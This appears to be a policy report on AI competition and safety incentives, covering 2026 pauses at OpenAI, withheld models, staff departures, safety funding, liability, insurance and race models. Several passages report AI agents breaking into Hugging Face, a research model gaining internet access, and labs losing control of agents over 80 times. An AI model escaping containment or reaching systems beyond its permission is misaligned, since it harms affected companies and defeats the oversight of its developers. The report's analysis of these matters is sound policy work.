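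Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists more cynical explanations for AI companies' caution that summer. The companies may have wanted to keep newcomers out, control their spending or cope with a shortage of computing power. He gives no evidence that these motives were decisive and takes seriously the possibility that the companies were simply afraid of what they were seeing. Saving money is a poor explanation for OpenAI's pause, because the company also took on extra monitoring and expensive engineering work.

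Competition for staff may have encouraged the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, competition can help safety as well as harm it, because a firm that risks losing customers by slowing down may also lose the staff it needs to compete if it refuses.

OpenAI released Astra in September with limits on access. It was the first model the company planned to release at the critical level for hacking, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the break-in. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI originally meant to release Astra, so they can't tell how long it delayed the model.

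### The September pause

OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause applied to both training and evaluation, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was a few days shorter than the August pause but covered more of the work on those models.

The new access problem arose a month after OpenAI announced stricter isolation in August, so those measures had not been enough. OpenAI then cut live internet access from its frontier training altogether and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Those 35 seconds do not include the time a person or program takes to decide to give the order. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gave them up to 30 more to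 rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI again stopped some of its most important work without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. There had been calls that month for the whole industry to slow down, but rivals had no obligation to stop.

### Models held back

Developers began withholding models before the current race. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had little commercial business to lose at the time.

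Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 may have been more expensive. It had finished training the model by that summer but delayed the release, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race began anyway. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT was far better known. This is the clearest case of a firm giving up an early lead, although nobody can know whether Claude would have been as successful as ChatGPT. It also supports Anthropic's later argument that restraint by one firm may not slow the others.

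In April 2026 Anthropic revealed a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It did not make the model generally available at the time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released some models to selected partners first. A firm loses some sales this way, but the delay can give people who maintain important software time to repair it.

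Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had proved hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

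The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's warning, because it happened during internal testing. A developer can also keep using a withheld model for research. It gives up revenue but may not fall far behind its competitors, so not releasing a model is a smaller sacrifice than not training or using it.

### Resignations and dismissals

Employees can see choices that firms do not publish. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after complaining about computing power for his team, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

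A month before Leike left, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team who later co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*. The company said he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comments, and a memo he had sent to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason. Outsiders have not seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts.

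Former employees' silence was hard to interpret in those years. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, former employees who criticized the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. In both versions of its policy compared above, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

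Several senior people had left OpenAI by August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Axios listed these departures in its report on the pause but gave no reasons for them. People also leave for better jobs or because they are tired, so these departures were not necessarily protests.

In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying publicly that it and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but defended the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, though it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The two men could see much of the same work and disagreed mainly about whether the company was acting responsibly.

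David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It could cite two recent pauses as evidence, but they do not refute Robinson's criticism, because a company can respond firmly to accidents and still have a culture that makes them more likely.

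On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

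A company has good reason to control sensitive information, because stolen research or security details could be dangerous. But sharing information with an outside evaluator can be part of safety work. OpenAI did not object to all such contact, since it agreed the following month to let METR work inside the company, but that doesn't show whether these dismissals were fair. The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, outsiders will hear less from employees about later decisions.

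### The missing comparison

The public record can make a firm look more or less cautious than it is. Suppose a firm faces 40 conflicts between safety and speed and chooses safety in 20 of them. It announces 10 of those choices, and employees reveal 4 of the 20 cases in which it chose speed. The firm then appears to have chosen safety 71% of the time, although it did so only half the time. If the firm says little and its employees leak a lot, the same conduct looks reckless. Nobody knows how many of these decisions at AI companies stay secret, so counting the known ones can't show how often the companies choose safety.

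Estimating the effect of competition is harder still, because it requires knowing what the same firm would have done without rivals. OpenAI's testing became much shorter between GPT-4 and o3 as competition grew, as most race models predict. But in those years OpenAI also automated its tests, released models more often and depended more on revenue. Any of these changes could have shortened testing even in a less competitive market.

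The pauses of 2026 also leave the effect of competition unclear. OpenAI was more cautious in August 2026 than in the spring of 2025, although it still had close rivals. In between, its agents had broken into other companies, which changed its view of the risk and exposed it to lawsuits and the loss of staff. Competition may have shortened the pauses without preventing them, but there is no similar firm without rivals that had the same accident to compare with OpenAI.

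Outside evaluators with access to internal records could make better comparisons. They could record each planned release date, the tests that staff requested and the reasons for any change, including in cases that never reach the press. They could also check whether Anthropic keeps a promise in its new policy. The company says that if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If it hurried despite such a lead, competition would be a much less convincing explanation for its choices.

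## How could safety research and resilience be funded?

Even a developer with a clear lead and no reason to hurry would leave some valuable safety research undone. Once a firm publishes a better way to detect a deceptive model, every other developer can use it for free, so the firm pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone.

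Suppose a discovery would cost $30 million and be worth $10 million to each of five developers, who sell in different countries and do not compete. A firm that paid for it alone would lose $20 million, even though the five together would gain $20 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $6 million and gain $4 million. But each would prefer that the other four paid, because it would then get the full $10 million benefit for free. The public would benefit too, so even a perfect agreement among the five would leave out research that is worth its cost only when the public's benefit is included.

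A firm could keep a safety discovery secret and sell it to other firms. But buyers cannot judge an idea before they see it, and afterwards they have less reason to pay. A patent is hard to enforce when a rival uses the method inside a private training run. Until other firms buy the discovery, their models stay as dangerous as before.

Shared internet security software was underfunded for years, although large technology companies could have afforded to support it. By 2014 much of the web relied on OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Within weeks Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies had each promised $100,000 a year for three years to a shared fund for software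 like OpenSSL.

AI firms publish safety research partly because it improves their reputation and helps them hire. The shortage of safety research is probably worst in work that brings neither benefit, such as checking another firm's results.

### Seven ways to pay

The main proposals differ in who pays, who picks the research and whether the money comes before or after the results.

| Method | Who pays | Who picks the research | When the money comes |
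|---|---|---|---|
| **Required budget share** | Each developer | The developer | Before results |
| **Public grants** | Taxpayers | Officials and reviewers | Before results |
| **Pooled industry fund** | Several developers | The fund | Before results |
| **Philanthropy** | Donors | Donors | Before results |
| **Tax credit** | The firm and taxpayers | The firm | After spending, whatever the results |
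| **Prize** | A sponsor | Contestants | After success |
| **Advance purchase promise** | A sponsor | Manufacturers | After delivery |

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed in the journal *Science* that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Under such a rule, a firm that wanted to spend another $2 on capability research would have to add $1 for safety, which would make competing on capabilities more expensive. Developers are far below that share. If the rule applied to research computing, Anthropic would have to raise the share it devotes to safety from 6% to a third, a more than fivefold increase.

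The rule's main weakness is that it depends on how safety is defined. Depending on what it counted, the invented developer with a $10 billion budget could report spending 5% or 50% of its budget, excluding the cost of serving customers, on safety. At 5% it would have to spend another $1.7 billion on safety, while at 50% it could cut its safety work by a third and still comply. The rule also lets each firm choose research that suits its own products and keep the results private, so it doesn't solve the public-good problem.

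Governments can require the researchers they fund to publish their results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 research proposals. Anthropic took in about £27 million every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Grants on this scale can support mathematicians and small laboratories but not experiments on the largest models. Every government also has a reason to let others pay for this research, and government priorities change. In 2025, for example, both Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

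In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in creating a pooled AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. A pool discourages free-riding if each firm promises to pay only when all the others do. In the five-firm example, a firm that refused would then lose its $4 million gain, because the research would not happen. The threat works only if the other four really would abandon research that was still worth doing without the fifth. It also doesn't stop a sixth developer from arriving later and reading the results without paying. The fund's small size suggests that its members have not solved these problems, or have made little effort to.

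Philanthropists can pay for work that no firm or government wants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to study how well AI models' scores on biology tests match what the models can do in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

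Much of the new philanthropic money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan wrote in September that $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed, and OpenAI has postponed its listing. Forty billion dollars a year would pay for more than a thousand grants the size of Redwood's, far more than the field could use soon. The money also depends on the success of the companies whose products make the research necessary, so a fall in AI shares or a long pause in development would shrink it.

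A tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends. In the five-firm example, one firm would do the $30 million project alone only if the credit covered more than two-thirds of the cost. Real credits are much smaller. Britain's main research credit is 20% before tax, and the American credit for testing drugs for rare diseases is 25%. A 20% credit would change the firm's decision only if the project was already worth at least $24 million to it. The credit would also subsidize research the firm would have done anyway. The general American research credit covers capability research as well as safety research, so nobody knows how much of it supports safety, and it may speed up the race.

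A funder that offers a prize pays only for success. In a contest that ended in August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the three teams whose AI systems were best at finding and repairing software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The finalists agreed to publish their systems so that other defenders could use them. But such a contest needs a test that contestants cannot easily game. Software repairs can be clearly tested, but there is no clear test yet for whether a model smarter than its examiners has safe goals.

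Advance purchase promises suit manufactured products. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at a guaranteed price. This gave manufacturers a reason to build factories, and more than 150 million children had received the vaccines by 2020. Companies had nearly finished developing the vaccines when the promise came, so this case is better evidence that such promises increase supply than that they produce inventions. A similar promise could pay for respirators or tamper-resistant chips. The sponsor must be able to describe the product in advance, which rules out most alignment research.

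### What resilience money buys

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm after a dangerous technology is in use. It is also a public good, and it helps no matter which firm or country caused the harm.

Patching critical software is the most immediate use of such money. Once a flaw is found, someone must write and test the repair, and every owner must install it. In 2017 attackers stole data on 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose repair had been available for two months. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, points out in *Resilience in the age of AI* that large companies can spend heavily on their own defences. He wants to concentrate on important organizations that cannot.

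OpenAI the company has a separate programme for this. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidized access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Because part of the commitment is access, it is hard to compare with cash. If access with a list price of $1 billion cost $400 million to provide, the company would give up only $400 million, and some recipients might later become paying customers. Recipients such as water companies still need staff who can act on what the models find.

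Biological defence needs equipment that works against diseases nobody has seen. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in waste water instead of testing for a list of known germs. If an outbreak doubles every three days, detecting it 12 days sooner means one-sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins. Zaremba also lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments. When Covid-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held about 42 million usable masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Stored masks bring in no money in a normal year, so hospitals and manufacturers have little reason to hold enough.

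Incident response requires people on call who can cut off a compromised system, warn others and restore clean copies of data. For AI agents, it also requires records of what the agents did and someone at the developer with the authority to stop them.

Backup systems that work without AI may look like waste until an emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A utility that hands its controls to AI can keep that option only if it pays for manual switches and for staff who practise using them. These measures would not help much against an AI system that could also defeat the defenders.

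### Developing protection first

Resilience also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Suppose a tool for designing viruses will exist in five years and a good defence in seven, and each year in between carries a 4% risk of disaster, for a total of about 8%. Funding that brings the defence forward by a year would cut the risk to 4%, and nobody would have to agree to delay the dangerous tool. Speeding up both by a year would leave the risk at 8%.

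The usual objection is that nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of technology apart. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments, partly to help make AI follow human intentions. The method later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the race between AI companies. It improved safety, but it is still hard to say whether that benefit outweighed the harm from speeding up the race.

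The objection is much weaker for physical protection. An attacker gains almost nothing when both sides have respirators, but may gain a great deal when both have a model that designs proteins. Funders can ask who would benefit if everyone had a given technology, and start with the technologies that most clearly favor defenders.

Developers can also restrict who uses a technology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) announces access to a biology model for vetted developers and US government partners, and describes this as "defensive acceleration". The description fits as long as the vetting works and nobody steals the model. But building the model may show competitors what is possible, and some may be less selective about their customers. The principle of defensive acceleration gives funders little guidance on AI research itself, where the same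 method often makes a model both safer and more useful.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's foundation could become by far the largest source of money for resilience. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity. The foundation had started that year with about $14 million.

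The OpenAI Foundation has promised, approved and paid very different amounts. Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that it expected to put $25 billion into resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but did not say how much would go to each. In March, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) had reported that the foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year. Inside Philanthropy (2026) notes that this billion also covers health, jobs and community programmes. For resilience alone, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was still finalizing more than $130 million in grants, which is less than 0.1% of its assets.

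By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) ("OpenAI Foundation Becomes America's Largest Charity by Assets"). This was up from about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of which appears to have been for community groups. The total isn't broken down to show resilience spending, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million for resilience has reached recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) does publish the amount of one set of grants, $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund some data of great public value. The same reason applies to safety research.

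The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the foundation holds mostly shares, which it cannot hand out as grants. This partly explains its slow start. The article also quotes Don Howard, head of another large foundation, who called the OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million round of grants "embarrassingly small" given OpenAI's resources.

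The law does not require the OpenAI Foundation to spend faster. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, and public charities have no minimum spending requirement. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion if its whole stake counted.

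The foundation's ties to the company are a harder problem. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's behaviour since its restructuring, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, up from one. One of the two is Christiano, who joined in September. If evidence of danger led OpenAI to slow down and its value fell by 20%, the foundation would lose about $33 billion, more than everything it has promised for resilience and life sciences. This creates a conflict of interest when the foundation pays researchers to look for dangerous faults in OpenAI's own models or funds independent evaluation, as it also plans to do, but not when it buys respirators.

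### What limits the effect of money?

The most obvious limit on what extra funding can achieve is the shortage of trained researchers. A new researcher needs years of training, often from a small number of experienced supervisors. If funding doubles in a year and the number of qualified people rises by a fifth, much of the extra money will raise salaries or sit unspent. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares in the company. AI may loosen this limit as it does more of the research. An outside group could then get more research done by buying computing power, though it would still need people able to judge the results.

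Computing power is expensive at the scale of frontier research. At $2 an hour for each chip, a $1 million grant pays for about 57 chips for a year, while developers train their largest models on tens of thousands or more. Some of the Alignment Project's researchers receive free cloud computing from Amazon for this reason. Many useful experiments need only small models, but researchers can't use those to find faults that appear only in the largest models.

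A grant does not give researchers access to a model that its developer will not share. A researcher with an ordinary account cannot inspect a model's internal workings or study it before release. Models that anyone can download allow closer study, but the best of them are some months behind the most capable models. Developers have a good reason to limit access, because each additional person with deep access makes a model easier to steal. But they can also refuse access to critics, which gives them influence over research they do not fund.

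Even when money produces better safety methods, the three racing labs in Gan's model use part of the improvement to go faster. The table shows the earlier example of a 25% improvement alongside larger ones, again starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep the same speed | Chance after labs speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
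| **25% higher** | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| **50% higher** | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| **Twice as high** | 32% | 44% | 29% |

A faster race therefore cancels 26–34% of the gain. Labs speed up because, with better safety research, another month of delay removes less danger, while the prize for arriving early stays the same. In the last row, they already use 95% of their computing power for capability research, the most the model allows, so they cannot speed up further.

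These percentages depend on the same assumed numbers as the rest of Gan's model. They may be too high, because the model's labs lose nothing when they take computing power away from customers, whereas real firms would lose revenue. Studies of road safety have found that seat belts saved many lives, although the economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars would take more risks and cancel out the benefit. The comparison is only partial, because drivers are not competing for a prize. Even in Gan's model, about two-thirds or more of the gain remains, so the effect is a reason to expect less from safety research but not to stop funding it.

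Gan also tested a rule requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If there were also a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. A rule like Bengio's, applied to research computing, would require a third of it to go to safety, which would cap capability research slightly lower, at 67% of a lab's computing power.

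## Which laws and charges would make caution pay?

A law can give a firm more reason to delay a risky product by making the firm pay more for harm the product causes, helping customers tell which products are safe, or banning untested releases. Extra money for safety research does not give the firm any more reason to delay.

This example uses the same hypothetical firm, which could spend $40 million on testing to cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $9 billion, including $4 billion for its customers. The firm owns $3 billion. The table shows what it gains or loses by waiting, in millions of dollars, when it has no rival and when a rival would take $50 million in profit during the delay.

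| | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **No law** | −30 | −80 |
| **$1 million fine for skipping the tests** | −29 | −79 |
| **Liability for all the harm** | −10 | −60 |
| **Disclosure that lets customers see the test results** | +10 | −40 |
| **Compulsory insurance, priced by risk** | +60 | +10 |
| **Tax equal to the expected harm to others** | +60 | +10 |

A ban on untested releases forces both the firm and its rival to wait, so the firm loses $30 million instead of $80 million. A firm that would never wait alone may therefore support such a ban.

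### Harm larger than the firm

Under a negligence rule, a firm has to compensate victims only if it took too little care, so a court has to decide how much testing was enough. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it was careful, so it decides for itself how much testing to do. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT makes both kinds of claim. The Florida Attorney General also wants Sam Altman to be personally liable. That would put some of the loss on the person making the decisions, though no executive could cover the losses from a catastrophe.

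Neither kind of liability solves the judgment-proof problem, which is that a firm can't pay more than it has. A firm with $3 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $5 billion or $500 billion, so it gains nothing from a precaution that would cut the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion. After human extinction, no court would exist to collect damages.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging firms for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of a $100 billion catastrophe. It could not pay the last $90 billion of damage, so it ignores expected harm of $90 million a year. Suppose also that the safety weaknesses behind this risk cause a $50 million accident once every ten years on average. If a court added $900 million in punitive damages (money beyond the victim's compensation)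 each time, the firm would pay an extra $90 million a year on average. It could afford that, and it would have a reason to fix the weaknesses.

The proposal works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones. A firm might train its AI agents to avoid the mistake that led to a fine and leave the catastrophe just as likely. The court would also need an estimate of the 0.1% risk, and doubling the estimate would double the award. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 18 times the compensation.

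In Tan's race model, well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction. A firm cannot tell beforehand whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or extinction, so the prospect of paying for a survivable disaster also discourages it from risking extinction. This deterrent is weak if the firm thinks a survivable disaster is unlikely, or if winning the race is worth more than a court could make it pay.

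Even perfect liability would not remove the reward for finishing first. In Gan's race model, labs that take into account all the hazard they add still move faster than they would under a common rule. Making them pay for others' losses as well as their own would slow them further.

### California's case against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, because OpenAI lost control of its agents but the damage was limited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from those practices.

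The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also makes an argument about externalities, objecting that everyone who relies on a connected computer has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

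No court has ruled on California's allegations, and OpenAI says it has worked openly to understand and correct its models' behaviour. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the state is singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Even if other labs did find the same problem, that doesn't show that OpenAI was careful enough. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although radios were not yet standard on tugs. California is relying on different laws, so that case doesn't decide this one. But a lawsuit against one firm does little to change an industry unless its rivals expect to be sued too.

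The penalties under California's unfair competition law could vary widely, depending on how the court counted violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, or about five minutes of its revenue in early 2026. If the court instead counted a misleading promise to each of a million customers, the limit would be $2.5 billion.

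A court could take away what a firm gained by being careless, which may be easier to estimate than the harm the firm risked. The hypothetical firm saves $40 million by skipping the tests, but the extra risk costs it $10 million, so it comes out $30 million ahead. It would run the tests only if it thought a court was at least 75% likely to take back the $40 million. Few regulators catch that large a share of offenders.

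A court order may matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay, because it works regardless of how much the company owns and can require better isolation or monitoring before a larger accident happens. But a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring for systems that the company's own experts struggle to control, and the order would not bind OpenAI's rivals.

Lawsuits also depend on evidence that the firm holds. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI responded to its demands with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If firms can keep near misses secret, a charge for them will fall mostly on the firms that report them.

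### Insurance and taxes

Compulsory insurance can make a firm take account of harm that it could never pay for on its own. If testing cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, the fair premium for $9 billion of cover falls from $180 million to $90 million. That $90 million saving makes testing worth doing even when the firm has a rival.

If the insurer can't tell whether the firm ran the tests, it charges the same premium either way, so the firm saves nothing on insurance by running them. Insurance can even make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers, refusing to cover reckless ones and making customers pay the first part of any loss. Trout adds that some insurers also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

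Whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard depends on the kind of risk. Customers already punish firms for everyday faults, so Trout sees little to gain from requiring insurance against those. Trout would require leading developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to insist that they be careful. A mutual might also fund safety research that no single firm would, because it would benefit from making all its members safer. Trout would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would be insuring itself with its own money.

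Trout expects no such insurer to form without a law. The argument is plausible, though Trout's employer sells AI insurance. It is hard to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened, and a single catastrophe could bankrupt a mutual with only a few members. American nuclear operators similarly buy private insurance and then share the cost of a very large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law also limits their liability to that amount, so they would not pay for damage beyond it. Insurance extends deterrence to larger accidents, but only up to a limit.

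A tax on risk has no such limit because the firm pays before anything goes wrong. If the government charged $90 million for each percentage point of risk, the hypothetical firm would save as much by testing as it would with insurance, even if the possible accident were too large for any insurer to cover.

But officials would have to estimate the risk to set the tax, and unlike an insurer, they would not lose money if their estimate was too low. A government could instead tax something easier to measure, such as the computing power used for training. That would make large models more expensive but would not reward testing, because a developer would owe the same tax whether or not it tested its model. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work by The Anh Han and others, which found that taxing unsafe development and subsidizing safe development can both reduce risk, but that only taxes can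 go too far and suppress useful innovation.

### When a minimum standard lowers safety

A minimum standard avoids some of these difficulties because the regulator only has to check that a product meets it. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong firm. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a second firm adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both firms can improve the system's safety, and they share the revenue.

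Suppose each unit of safety work brings in $4 million, which the two firms split equally. One unit costs either firm $1 million, two cost $4 million and three cost $9 million. With no rule, each firm adds one unit, because a second would cost it another $3 million but earn it only $2 million.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have at least 1.6 units of safety and makes the second firm responsible for meeting that minimum. The developer can stop its own safety work, knowing that the second firm will have to do all of it. This saves the developer $1 million, while the fall in safety from 2 units to 1.6 reduces its revenue by only $0.8 million.

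| | Developer's safety work | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| **Product must reach 1.6** | 0 | 1.6 | $3.2 million | $0.64 million |
| **Developer must reach 2 and product must reach 4** | 2 | 4 | $4 million | $4 million |

In this example, a standard below 1.5 changes nothing, and one between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues find that some weak standard makes the product less safe whenever the developer would otherwise do some safety work and the second firm would make a profit.

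The last row shows how rules on both firms can leave both better off. Each firm pays for its own safety work but gets only half the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. The rules commit them to doing more. This benefit depends on customers paying for safety, so a standard that prevents harm to outsiders could still cost both firms money.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models a provider and several competing travel agencies, Nikita Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never reduces safety investment, whichever level it applies to. Tsoy says this result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they simplified costs and left out competition between the second firms and the details of bargaining.

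One such detail is when the firms agree on a price. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms divide the revenue before the developer starts work, so the developer gains nothing by saving the second firm money. Tsoy's provider does its safety work before negotiating its fees, so it can charge customers for some of what it saves them. Under the 1.6 standard, one unit of work by the developer would save the second firm $1.56 million. If the developer could recover half of that, it would gain $1.58 million, including its share of the extra revenue. The work costs $1 million, so the developer would keep doing it.

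Real contracts include both arrangements, so it is safer not to put the whole burden on the firms that adapt an AI model. Neither economic model predicts that a moderate standard for the developer will reduce safety. But Tsoy warns that a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using AI. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator enforces the rules perfectly.

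### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also try to buy safety by giving developers cheap computing power. Whether this works depends on how much harder a system is to keep safe as it improves. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a firm uses an amount *y* of computing power to improve performance, *p*, and an amount *x* to improve safety, *s*:

*p = By^β* and *s = Ax^α/p^θ*

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75% chance. *A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* describe how quickly more computing power improves safety and performance. A larger *θ* means a larger tradeoff between safety and performance.

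Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the firm doubles both *x* and *y*. If *θ* is 0.5, *s* rises by 19%, which raises a 75% chance of avoiding disaster to 78%. If *θ* is 1.5, *s* falls by 16% and the chance drops to 72%. Among identical competitors, cheaper computing power improves safety only if *θ* is less than *α/β*. Above that value, cheaper computing power intensifies the race, and raising its price would improve safety.

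A small subsidy to a single firm can increase the danger if the firm uses it mainly to improve performance. A large enough subsidy puts the firm so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, which leaves it free to concentrate on safety. In the model, the chance of disaster then approaches zero.

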